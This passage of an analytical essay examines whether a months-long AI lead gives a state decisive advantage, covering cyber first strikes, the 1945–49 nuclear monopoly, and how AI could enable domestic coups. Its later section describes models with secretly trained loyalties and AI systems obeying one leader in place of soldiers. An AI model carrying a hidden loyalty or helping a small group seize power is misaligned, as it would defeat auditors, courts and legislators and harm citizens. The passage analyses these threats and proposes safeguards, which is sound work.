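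A strike meant to prevent retaliation has to work almost everywhere, though, so unpredictable results may be the harder problem. If attacks on 100 systems each have an independent 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.6 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, each attack would need a 99.9 percent chance of success. Sandworm's second attack on the Ukrainian grid partly failed because of a detail in how the equipment read addresses. Better simulations could catch more such mistakes, but the attacker can't rehearse on the real systems without alerting the victim. A nuclear power could also still retaliate with missiles.

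*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. It also considers how AI might affect each of 48 propositions about cyber conflict from other scholars, including that superiority is fleeting and that states can quickly replace lost capabilities. AI could make both of these more true, since a leader's model can replace a lost exploit sooner and a follower's model can find the leader's flaws sooner. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence.

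Mazarr objects to the idea of a decisive moment. He argues that if AI improves through many small steps, no single step lets one country impose its will on the other. Progress so far does seem to have come mostly in small steps, although the step in cyber ability in April 2026 was large. His argument would be much weaker if automated research produced several years of progress in a few months.

The follower's opportunity can expire too, because it may be able to stop the leader now but not later. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that each state threaten to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance, an arrangement they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack, because there is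 no obvious threshold. He thinks such a policy would commit both sides to starting a war over ambiguous evidence.

In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, belief in a first-mover advantage was associated with a more aggressive response. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparing to survive a rival's lead instead of relying on winning the race. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and would develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons as they appear. The strategy borrows from the Cold War, when each side could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, so neither had a reason to strike first.

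An anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself, so a country that withstands the first year could be hopelessly behind in the second. This objection depends on leads growing. If they stay at about seven months and AI abilities grow at the recent pace, resilience is a cheap way to remove most of the value of an early strike.

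Jackson adds that the leader may not benefit most in the long run, because AI will also cause accidents and disruption. Suppose two countries each gain 10 points a year from advanced AI. The first starts seven months earlier but loses 4 points a year to accidents, while the second is more careful and loses 2. The second overtakes the first two years and four months after the first starts. These figures are invented, and they leave out anything the first country might do during the seven months to hold the second back.

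### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly on the most destructive weapon in the world lasted four years, about seven times as long as the average American lead over China in AI. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin for almost 11 months in 1948 and 1949.

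The Soviet Union might have gone further if the United States had not had the bomb. But the Americans couldn't easily have turned their lead into permanent dominance. As late as 1948 they had fewer than 100 bombs, with slow bombers to deliver them, and it isn't clear that they could have crippled the Soviet economy. They would also have had to be willing to kill enormous numbers of people in a country that had recently been their ally.

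The case is a warning against assuming that a monopoly on a powerful technology brings control over a rival. An AI leader may be able to do more than the case suggests, because a developer can copy a finished model at once, while each bomb took scarce material and months of work. Chips still limit how many copies can run, but they are already in data centres when the model is finished.

### Seizing power at home

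A few months' lead could be more dangerous inside a country than between countries. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over even an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that do their jobs might not refuse.

They describe three ways in which this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that person alone. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into models that others then install. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. A few months would go further with some of these than with others:

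| Route to power | What a few months might cover | What would take longer | Who could stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI replaces people | changing the instructions of systems already in use | building robots and replacing most of an army | legislators, courts, and soldiers who still have their jobs |
| Secretly loyal AI | training the loyalty into a model | getting the army or ministries to depend on it | independent auditors, and buyers who use several suppliers |
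| Exclusive access to the best AI | planning, hacking, and influencing key people | taking over the institutions that use force | rival developers, staff who report misuse, and the security services |

Events in South Korea show how much it matters that soldiers are human. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the parliament voted it down within three hours. Soldiers had entered the building but didn't prevent the vote. If machines that obeyed only the president had guarded the doors, the legislators might not have got in. No country has replaced its army with such machines, and a seven-month lead is too short to do it from scratch.

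Secret loyalties fit a short lead better. The developer needs to stay ahead only until the armed forces choose its model. The loyalty then remains even if a competitor builds a better model, much as the web shells on Exchange servers remained after the patch. The armed forces would have to find the loyalty or replace the model, and they may do neither if they don't suspect anything.

Gartzke argues that a disruption has a lasting effect only if force or something similar follows it. This condition is easier to meet at home, because a group that takes over its own government doesn't need to conquer anyone. The state's forces are already there. The group could then preserve its domestic lead by using the law to shut down competing AI developers.

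The lead that matters here is over other people in the same country. If several American companies have comparable models, none of their chief executives has exclusive access to the best AI. A government that put all advanced AI development into one secret project could create a dangerous lead at home without getting any further ahead of China. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend sharing the strongest systems with several independent groups, auditing models for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier.

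A foreign rival that catches up would do little for people living under the new regime. It could keep the regime from dominating other countries, but it would have no duty to restore parliament for the people under that regime and might prefer to make a deal with their rulers. Open-weight models from abroad could help somewhat more, since a newspaper or a court's technical staff could run one without the developer's permission and use it to test government software for hidden loyalties. But such tests would help only if a judge could still order the software removed and the officials in charge of it obeyed.
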